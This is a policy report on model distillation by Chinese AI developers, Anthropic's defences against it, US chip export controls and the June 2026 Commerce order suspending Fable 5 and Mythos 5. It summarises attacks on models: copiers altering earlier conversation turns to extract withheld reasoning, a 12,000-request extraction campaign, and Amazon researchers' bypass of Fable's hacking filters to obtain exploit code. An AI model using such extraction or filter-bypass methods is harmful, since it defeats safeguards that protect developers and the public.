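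Tian is right that distillation is common. Anthropic itself says frontier developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic objects to fake accounts and copying without permission, and Tian's general defence of distillation doesn't address either. The ministry didn't discuss particular accounts or dates in its reply. The public therefore can't check the accusations, though they are detailed, and the denials are too general to test.

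American competitors also have a reason to copy models, so a ban on Chinese customers covers only some of the companies that might do it. *Wired* reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, accusing OpenAI's technical staff of breaking terms that forbid using Claude to build competing products or train competing models. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' systems was standard in the industry. The dispute did not establish that OpenAI had trained on Claude's answers.

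### Making the answers less useful

Blocking accounts has not been enough, so Anthropic has also tried to reduce what a copier learns from each answer. Its August 2026 risk report, which covers events up to 15 July, describes these defences and an attempt to measure them. In it, Anthropic defines a distillation attack as the "unauthorized, systematic extraction" of a model's transcripts to train another model, by getting around controls such as regional limits (quoted in thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*).

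*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) counts an attack as successful only if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and the student model makes a real gain on tests of coding, hacking or biology in which it works through tasks by itself.

The first condition is easy to meet. Even if each transcript contained a hundred exchanges, Alibaba's busiest day would have produced nearly 30,000 transcripts. Anthropic would have to block almost everything to keep a determined copier below the threshold, so a defence has more scope to prevent the second condition from being met.

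Anthropic mainly tries to prevent copying by summarising what its models write. Since Opus 4, customers have by default seen a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. During long tasks, the model also writes short notes between its actions, for instance to explain why it is about to open a certain file, and a model trained to copy it can learn from those notes too. Anthropic therefore uses Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, to replace any note of 50 to 500 tokens with a shorter paraphrase.

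Anthropic tested these defences by trying to copy its own models. It fine-tuned base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, on transcripts from its live service and then tested them. The defences clearly reduced the fine-tuned models' gains in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. This is possibly because more of what helps in biology is in the facts of the final answer, which paraphrasing the working does not change, but the published accounts of the test do not confirm this or rule it out.

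Anthropic judged the defences "not yet highly robust" against someone trying to get around them. A fault also weakened the paraphrasing on one of its services for a few days after Fable 5's launch. As of 15 July, the full set of defences protected only Fable 5, while Alibaba's campaign targeted older Opus models.

The September disclosures support that caution. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek both found a way to recover full reasoning that it had withheld. An unnamed developer ran more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting the reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the developer built a larger campaign on the ones that worked. Someone who automates the search can run thousands of failed attempts to find the few techniques they need.

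Copiers had changed the earlier parts of conversations to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Anthropic has since blocked new API accounts from doing this with Fable 5.1. The company has also built programs called classifiers that look for signs of copying, and it tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation so it can act against them together.

Some of these measures also hurt honest customers. A programmer who wants to know why the model deleted a file now gets a paraphrase of its notes, which makes the model's work harder to supervise. Thezvi accepts that loss as necessary to prevent distillation, but there is no sign that Anthropic exempts customers it trusts from the paraphrasing.

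### How much of China's progress comes from copying?

Anthropic argued in February that the rapid advances of the companies it accused "depend in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. It has an interest in that conclusion because it supports limits on chip exports to China, and China's progress is the most obvious evidence that those limits have failed. If the progress came from copying, that evidence is weaker. Anthropic also argues that large-scale copying itself requires advanced chips, which would be another reason to restrict them.

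Anthropic found in its experiments that distillation can produce large gains with fewer exchanges than the accused companies collected, which supports part of the argument. The companies are also unlikely to have kept paying for relay services and replacing accounts if they were learning nothing. But evidence of what copying could contribute gives little indication of how much it did contribute to a model such as Qwen 3.7. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the copied transcripts, which only Alibaba could do.

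There is also evidence that Chinese developers can manage without copying American models. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who reviewed DeepSeek's R1 paper for *Nature*, said he could not rule out that R1 had learned from OpenAI's reasoning. But other groups' attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's method suggested to him that it was probably good enough without such help. A reasonable guess is that copying saves Chinese developers time and money on skills that American models already have, and that without it they would still build strong models, somewhat later.

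Chinese models are not far behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, the research group Epoch AI (2026) had estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The two figures measure different skills, so they don't show that China narrowed the gap in the autumn.

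Neither figure can show whether the bans work. A three-month gap might have been one month without them, or exactly the same. The gap also depends on chip limits, money, talent and the decision to publish weights at all. Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. Ergo's gap is longer than Moonshot's even though the bans don't target Amazon, so a long gap doesn't prove that a ban is working.

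These comparisons also leave out models that the companies keep private. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that it has an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and does not plan to release it. Distilling a model requires querying it, so keeping a model private protects it from this kind of copying more completely than any regional ban, but also prevents paying customers from using it.

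## What have the companies done about export controls on chips?

A company that copies another's model still needs chips to train its own version and run it for customers. The best chips come from American designers, above all Nvidia, and the United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. Anthropic has lobbied for tighter limits. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have put more effort into seeking looser rules for friendly countries where they sell services or build data centres. The BIS rule of November 2026 also limits who can rent advanced chips in data centres abroad.

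### Why chip rules matter to companies that sell no chips

The controls limit what Chinese rivals can build and sell. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips, and running it for customers takes more. In July 2026 Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because demand for its Kimi K3 model was straining its supply of chips, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. Some of the people it turned away may have gone to an American company.

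Chip rules also affect where American developers can build. Power and land for a data centre can be easier to find abroad, but sending advanced chips there is an export even if an American company will own and use them. Developers also rent computing from cloud companies and local operators. If an operator loses its Chinese tenants, it may have spare capacity for an American developer, or it may no longer be able to pay for the building.

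### Anthropic's case for tighter controls

In *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), Anthropic supported the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have put close allies in a top tier with few restrictions, hostile states in a bottom tier with strict controls, and most other countries in between. Buyers in the middle tier could have bought up to the equivalent of 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a licence. Anthropic wanted a lower threshold because smugglers could split a large order into several small ones. It also wanted more money for enforcement, and more chips for middle-tier countries that had secure data centres and signed agreements with the US government. Two weeks after Anthropic published the paper, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

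In January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy on direct sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review applications case by case if the seller meets certain conditions, where previously they presumed they would deny them. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites in most other countries, so a Chinese company could have a better chance of getting the chips in Shanghai than in Singapore. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the sales "crazy" and compared them to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" in an interview reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026).

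Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, gives the company's fullest argument for export controls. Anthropic expects AI to become powerful enough by 2028 to change the military balance and make mass repression much easier. It argues that the US and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stop chip smuggling, remote access and distillation. It also argues that a larger lead would give American developers more time for safety work, because they would be under less pressure to release models quickly.

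Anthropic's argument is hard to test because it can account for almost any amount of Chinese progress. The company credits the controls when Chinese models are behind and points to loopholes and copying when they are close, though both explanations may be right.

The policy also suits Anthropic's business. The company doesn't sell to China, so it has little revenue there to lose, and its Chinese rivals offer cheaper models. Chips that Nvidia can't sell to China are available to American buyers, including Anthropic.

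### What OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta have argued

OpenAI has accepted controls on China while asking for easier exports elsewhere. In a July 2024 article in the *Washington Post*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the government to clarify how it would apply export controls to data centres around the world. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that it would keep the Diffusion Rule's three tiers but move more countries into the top one, so that more of the world would use American AI. By August 2025, Altman sounded doubtful about the controls. When CNBC asked whether sending fewer chips to China would work, he said "my instinct is that doesn't work" and suggested that China might build its own factories or find other workarounds. His answer was offhand, and OpenAI didn't present it as a new policy. But at the time, OpenAI needed US government approval to send chips to a large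 data centre project in Abu Dhabi, which it had announced three months earlier.

Google and Microsoft, which rent out computing power around the world, objected to the Diffusion Rule in early 2025. Google told the White House that the rule put a disproportionate burden on American cloud providers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the government to drop the limits on how many chips middle-tier countries could receive but keep the security requirements for data centres. He warned that those countries might otherwise turn to China.

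Microsoft took a stricter line on sales to China, and in November 2025 it backed the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have made chipmakers offer chips to American buyers before selling them to China or other countries under arms embargoes. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google and Meta had taken no position. Congress left the bill out of that year's defence legislation. Microsoft's two positions are consistent with its interests, since it buys huge numbers of chips and wants to install them in many countries. Google's interests are more mixed because it also designs its own chips and supplies them to other American developers.

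Meta has said more about sharing models than about selling chips. In a July 2024 essay defending open models, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argued that closing models would not keep them from China, because a model that fits on a thumb drive is fairly easy to steal. Meta buys chips on the same scale as its rivals but doesn't have a large cloud business, so it had less to lose from limits on serving foreign customers.

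### The case against chip controls

Nvidia has the most direct financial interest in selling to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%. He argued that the controls had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips, and that the US would be better off if China's many AI engineers kept building on American technology. After Anthropic described smugglers who hid processors in fake baby bumps or packed them with live lobsters, Nvidia accused it of telling "tall tales".

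Some people who don't sell chips make a similar argument. The economist Martin Chorzempa said in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) that export controls always encourage alternative suppliers to develop. He compared them with restrictions on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, which have led other countries to look into mining their own.

Anthropic replies that China was spending heavily on its own chip industry years before the controls began. It also cites an analysis of Nvidia's plans and those of the Chinese chipmaker Huawei, which estimated that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The percentage could fall even if Huawei's output grows, as long as Nvidia's grows faster. The disagreement is partly about timing, because controls could speed up China's chip industry and still leave its AI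 developers short of chips for the next few years, the period Anthropic cares about most.

### The November 2026 rule on renting chips

The rental gap in the earlier rules dates from 2009, when BIS issued an opinion that the EAR did not cover computing power provided over a network. It repeated that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. Earlier in 2026, BIS reminded exporters that they needed a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign sites. But it let genuine data centre operators keep using the chips they already had, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

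BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of this gap. Exporters need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies from Macau or arms-embargoed countries such as China. Officials will decide applications case by case. An operator that already has the chips also needs a licence to start serving such a customer. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, are exempt.

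"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of how much calculation a group of chips can do, according to Morrison Foerster. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equated 790 million units with roughly 50,000 high-end chips when BIS published the Diffusion Rule in January 2025. At that rate of about 15,800 units per chip, the new threshold is about 760 chips, or fewer if they are newer and more powerful. This is far too few to train a frontier model, so the rule also covers much smaller projects.

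BIS also added a licence requirement for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion high. The requirement does not apply if the company receiving or using the chips, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. The exporter must still report these shipments.

The rule came out during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer. Yang (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang calls Megaspeed ties normal amid Washington's spy probe* that investigators suspected a Megaspeed executive of spying for China, and that Huang said Nvidia's dealings with the company were normal. Public Trust Tracker (2026) noted in *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* that most of the account came from unnamed officials. Megaspeed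 was also suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips, according to McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026).

BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

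### What a developer with overseas data centres must do

An American developer has fairly little to change if it alone uses its chips abroad, and more if it rents out spare capacity or shares a site with other tenants. The table applies the rule to some simple cases with H100-class chips.

| Case | Is a licence needed? |
|---|---|
| An American developer sends chips to its own data centre in Malaysia | No, but the exporter must report the shipment |
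| A Singapore company buys chips for a data centre in Malaysia and will rent them to local firms | Yes |
| A data centre in Norway buys chips to rent 1,000 of them to a company based in China | Yes |
| The same data centre rents that company 500 chips and has no other such customers | No, unless linked sites bring the total above the threshold |

The developer or its data centre operator must first find out where each tenant and its ultimate parent are based. BIS also expects "robust due diligence" on direct and indirect ownership or control. Anthropic's ownership policy is similar but uses a different test. A Singapore company whose majority owners are individuals in China would be banned from Claude, but might not need a licence to rent chips if neither it nor a parent company had its headquarters in China.

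The operator must then add up the computing power these customers use. It must count data centres together if they are networked to share work and data as a single system, so dividing 1,000 chips between two connected buildings doesn't lower the total. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Operators also need to keep checking their customers, because a small one may later rent more chips or be bought by a Chinese company.

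Operators already serving such customers above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days to continue, or "face future export restrictions". AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) gives the deadline as 17 February 2027. According to Morrison Foerster, the government also made contestable claims about the legal status of some earlier arrangements, so operators may face questions about rentals they had thought were legal.

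The exemption for American companies covers only the five added countries. BIS also restored older licence requirements for several groups of countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Developers that want to build there still need the US government's approval.

### Do chip controls slow Chinese developers?

The best evidence that the controls work comes from Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek. In remarks to investors that leaked in July 2026, he said DeepSeek needed 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips to train a frontier model, but Huawei could supply only 16,000 (8%). Transformer, which supports the controls, reported that Huawei expected to make 750,000 chips that year for all its customers, so DeepSeek's request alone would have taken more than a quarter of them. Liang expected the shortage to last at least three years and called it "basically unsolvable" for now.

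Liang had a reason to blame a chip shortage, since he was explaining DeepSeek's position to its investors. But he was speaking privately, and the admission was awkward for a Chinese company. Anthropic says executives at other leading Chinese developers have also named computing power as a main constraint.

Their complaints show that Chinese developers are short of chips, but not how much further ahead those developers would be without the controls. American developers also want more chips than they can get. China's best models were only months behind the American ones in late 2026, so the shortage has not kept Chinese developers far behind.

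One reason may be that many restricted chips reached them anyway. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said Moonshot had used Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips for Kimi K3, either smuggled into China or rented in Thailand. *No Red Flags* (2026), by Nanos, Patel and Sherman of the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, that is roughly 750,000 chips, about as many as Huawei expected to make in 2026. Nvidia's chips are also generally more powerful than Huawei's.

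Part of their evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending to China. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. Many of these servers are ordinary ones that anyone can sell to China. Nanos and colleagues think a large share are AI servers because those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each. The prices make large-scale smuggling plausible, but they don't show which chips are inside. The 1.5-gigawatt estimate also relies on private data that the firm sells to subscribers.

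If the estimate is roughly right, it weakens both sides' claims. So many chips got past the controls that China's progress does not prove strict controls would fail, and Anthropic cannot give the controls full credit for the American lead.

China is also finding ways to use its own chips. Zhipu built a 1-gigawatt data centre with only domestic chips, according to Transformer. But a data centre's power use is a poor measure of how much computing it does, because less efficient chips need more electricity for the same work. A strong model trained entirely on Chinese chips would be better evidence that China can do without Nvidia.

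The November rule has already disrupted business. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the new list, and some data centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. It is too early to tell whether the disruption has slowed work on any Chinese model. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may train their models in China and use foreign data centres to run them for customers.

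Chinese companies can also use American chips legally by building data centres in the United States and operating them from abroad, according to Nanos and colleagues. Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would stop Chinese companies from renting American computing power through the cloud.

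## What happened when the US government put export controls on an AI model?

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreigner use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its two newest models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreigners, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce withdrew the requirement on 30 June. No court ruled on whether the department had the power to impose it, so the department could impose a similar requirement on Anthropic or another developer.

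### Before June 2026

The government had come close to controlling models once before. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have added the weights of some advanced models to BIS's control list as entry 4E091. The entry covered the weights themselves, not customers who only send a model questions. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that models with published weights were also exempt, since nobody can contain weights after they are published.

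BIS gave up on the rule in May 2025, but the entry for weights stayed in the regulations until BIS formally removed it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. The entry was therefore still in the regulations, though unenforced, when Commerce wrote to Anthropic in June, but Commerce relied on other powers.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave an earlier Mythos model to selected organisations so that they could find flaws in their software before hackers did. It soon wanted to add about 70 companies, for a total of roughly 120. The White House told Anthropic that it opposed the plan, according to an unnamed official cited in The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials reportedly worried that the wrong people would gain access to the model's hacking skills, and that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to serve more customers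 as well as the government. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

The White House had no specific legal power to stop the expansion. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* pointed out that Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, and that the government's leverage was the threat of making a bad relationship worse. Anthropic and the government had fallen out over the company's refusal to let the military use its software without conditions. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

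On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), to set up a voluntary scheme for reviewing new models. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing a model. Officials had 60 days to design the scheme, so it was probably unfinished when Commerce wrote to Anthropic on 12 June.

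### The bypass and the letter

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters that blocked most requests about hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive work. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

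Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, then found a way around those filters. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials.

Accounts of what happened next conflict. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to his account, as summarised in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. An unnamed official also said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

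Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The technique had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Haiku 4.5, could also write the attack code.

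If those tests are right, cutting foreigners off from Fable did not deny China anything the bypass had revealed. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they covered only the flaws Amazon's researchers had reported. Someone more skilled might have got further with the same technique, though Anthropic says the bypass exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

Some reports gave another motive, a fear that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) says that this account had a single source and that Anthropic said officials had never raised the issue.

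The letter, signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could access either model. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

### Why Americans lost access too

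Anthropic explained the full shutdown by saying it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It already blocked access from some countries and asked some users for identity documents, but neither measure was designed for an order like this. A location check, for example, can't distinguish an Indian engineer in Seattle from an American one.

Checking every user's passport would not have been enough either. Foreigners with US permanent residence were exempt, so Anthropic would also have needed immigration records. With business customers, Anthropic often deals with an employer and never learns who is using Claude. Some of those customers build their own apps on Claude, and the users of those apps are even further removed from Anthropic.

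Anthropic's explanation is convincing for Fable, which the company said was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It is less convincing for Mythos, because Anthropic knew the few organisations that had it and could have asked them to keep foreign staff from using it. But a large firm would have struggled to sort its employees by nationality on a Friday evening. Reddie suggests that shutting everyone out may also have served a political purpose.

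Anthropic could identify its own foreign staff more easily, but losing them posed a different problem. Rozenshtein warned that a control on the weights might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. He thought that over time it would also make it very difficult for American developers to recruit the foreign talent they depend on. Employment law also limits how far a company can choose staff by nationality.

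### How the models came back

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners, named in an annex, to use Mythos 5. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. The government approved whole organisations, so they didn't have to check employees' nationality or separate foreign staff from their colleagues.

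The second letter did not exempt Fable, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first and Fable, which had stronger filters, stayed unavailable. That makes some sense if the government was more worried about unknown users than about the model itself, because a list of approved organisations did not help with a product open to the public.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms the date. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick confirmed the decision on X and said the government had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

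In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models. Those are the terms Lutnick stated, as reported in The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's own list of commitments is more specific:

- It will give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with the safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
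- It will tell them about significant bypasses and share its reports on misuse before publishing them.
- It will set aside staff and a "significant" amount of computing power for joint research and government testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security standard.

Anthropic also trained a new filter against the Amazon technique, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. When the filter blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the settlement inconveniences customers too. By Anthropic's account, researchers at Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, agreed that both the old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were that strong, it is harder to see why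 Commerce had to cut off every foreign user.

Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned only to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for other American and foreign partners. Officials therefore still had a say in who could use Mythos after the licence requirement ended.

### OpenAI's staged release

The administration also limited the release of an OpenAI model that June, but without using export controls. The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

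OpenAI released the preview on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly reopened access to Mythos. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), it went to around 20 companies that the government had approved. Quartz reported that the chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access one customer at a time. OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, suggested that officials had much less control, saying only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government.

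OpenAI complied but said this kind of process should not "become the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including defenders of computer systems. It called the limited preview the best route to a wider launch within weeks. On 8 July the administration cleared the wider launch, according to an Axios report quoted in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

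The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that OpenAI was bound to take note of what had happened to Anthropic. The inference is reasonable because the request came less than two weeks after the Commerce letter. But OpenAI did not say that anyone had threatened it, and it was already working with the administration on the voluntary scheme.

### What law did Commerce use?

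Bloomberg published the 12 June letter four days later, showing that Commerce had cited two provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the EAR, and allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), is a section of the EAR that lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users, or be used for military intelligence, in certain countries, including China and Russia.

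The second provision is much narrower than the order. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for seeing a risk. But the firm says there is no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds, whatever the user's country or purpose.

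The government could reply that a user's country is weak evidence of who receives the answers. A ban on Chinese users alone would miss many who go through relay services. This is a practical reason for a broad order, but it does not show that the regulation allows one.

Both provisions also depend on there being an export of something the law controls. Commerce could mean the model's weights, the dangerous answers it might give, or any use of the running model. Each reading reaches different people:

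| What Commerce controls | Whom the control reaches | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign staff who work with them | Customers never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers, such as attack code | Foreign users who get those answers | The letter named the models and did not mention particular answers |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | BIS has long treated remote use of software as outside the EAR |

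The order is easiest to defend as applied to staff who can open the weights files, because those files are the technology itself. Most of the legal argument is about ordinary users.

### Does a model's answer "release" the model?

Critics say that letting someone use Fable does not count as a release, because the user gets only text back. BIS usually uses "release" to mean handing over part of the technology, such as source code.

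Three BIS opinions on cloud services, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, support this view. Companies have relied on them for years, and they were still on the BIS website in late June 2026, according to Mayer Brown.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend BIS's powers to cover foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Critics take this as a sign that BIS didn't already have that power. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, because legislators sometimes pass a law just to settle a doubt.

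The Harvard Law Review essay also suggests that Anthropic might have used an exception for software that is already widely distributed. This suggestion fits poorly with the essay's main argument, because if using Fable does not release the model, it is hard to say that Anthropic has distributed the model to the public by letting people use it.

### The best case for the government

Rozenshtein's most promising argument for Commerce is that some of Fable's answers might themselves be controlled technology. The EAR define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, which can include hacking tools. If Fable gives a foreign user working attack code, the user has plainly received that code, so the argument avoids the question of whether the user has seen the model.

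The argument supports a ban on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on all foreign use. A student in Toronto who asks for help with an essay receives nothing the EAR would control. To justify blocking her access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to keep dangerous answers from other users. That depends on how serious the Amazon bypass was, which the two sides disputed. The letter also controlled the models as a whole, but an answer a model has not yet written looks like the "potential access" that BIS said in 2016 was not a release.

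Commerce could also argue that if someone can copy much of a model's ability by asking it enough questions, which is called distillation, then selling access is not very different from handing the model over. Anthropic's own accusations against Chinese companies are some of the strongest support for this argument.

The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing Fable's answers to object code, the version of software that machines run. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes, with difficulty, recover source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably does not make an answer from Fable a controlled release.

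Distillation also doesn't reveal the original model's weights or design, so it is hard to say what technology the model's answers released. The risk of distillation is a better reason to limit suspicious bulk use than to cut off every foreigner. The argument is fairly strong as policy, but acting on it would probably require a new law.

Another statute might not have helped. US sanctions law can apply to cloud services, but it bars controls on "informational materials", which might include an AI model or its answers. The sanctions office also has no equivalent of the is-informed letter that let Commerce act within hours.

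### When is a model dangerous enough to control?

Hoefer describes two ways a government might decide which models to restrict. It can ask whether a model gives an adversary something unavailable elsewhere, or it can restrict any model with a sensitive ability, even if other models have it too.

Anthropic's defence relied on the first approach. If a Chinese model that anyone can download finds the same flaws, a control on Fable costs American firms money and protects very little. There is also a serious argument for the second approach. A government cannot take back an ability once it has spread, so waiting for proof that a model is uniquely dangerous may mean acting too late. The second approach is also easier to apply, because officials do not have to know what every other model can do.

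Neither approach fits Commerce's action well. Under the first approach, the reported bypass was a poor reason to act if Anthropic's tests were right. Under the second, officials should also have restricted other models with comparable hacking abilities, but Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to do so. Anthropic said that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases by frontier developers.

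This unequal treatment added to suspicions that the order was part of the administration's quarrel with the company. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Sacks's less hostile explanation is that Anthropic became a target because it would not fix the problem or withdraw the model when asked. The public evidence does not show which motive mattered more. A published standard would have made the decision easier to judge. CAISI already tests frontier models, but Hoefer notes that no public rule specified which test results should lead to which restrictions.

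### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Anthropic did not challenge the letter in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued the government in federal court in Washington, DC, on 23 June. It asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction to stop enforcement in the meantime, according to The Next Web (2026).

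According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion LegalTech argued in its complaint in *Legion LegalTech v. United States* that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. It also argued that the models or their answers were informational materials.

Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so the court never decided whether using a model is an export. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of Legion's lawyers says that without clear rules, every company that builds on American AI faces "the same threat of arbitrary disruption".

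HSF Kramer concluded that negotiating may be faster for companies than suing. The dates support this, since Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion filed its complaint. But negotiating leaves the government's claim to this power untested in court, so the next company to receive a letter will have no ruling to rely on.

### What companies changed

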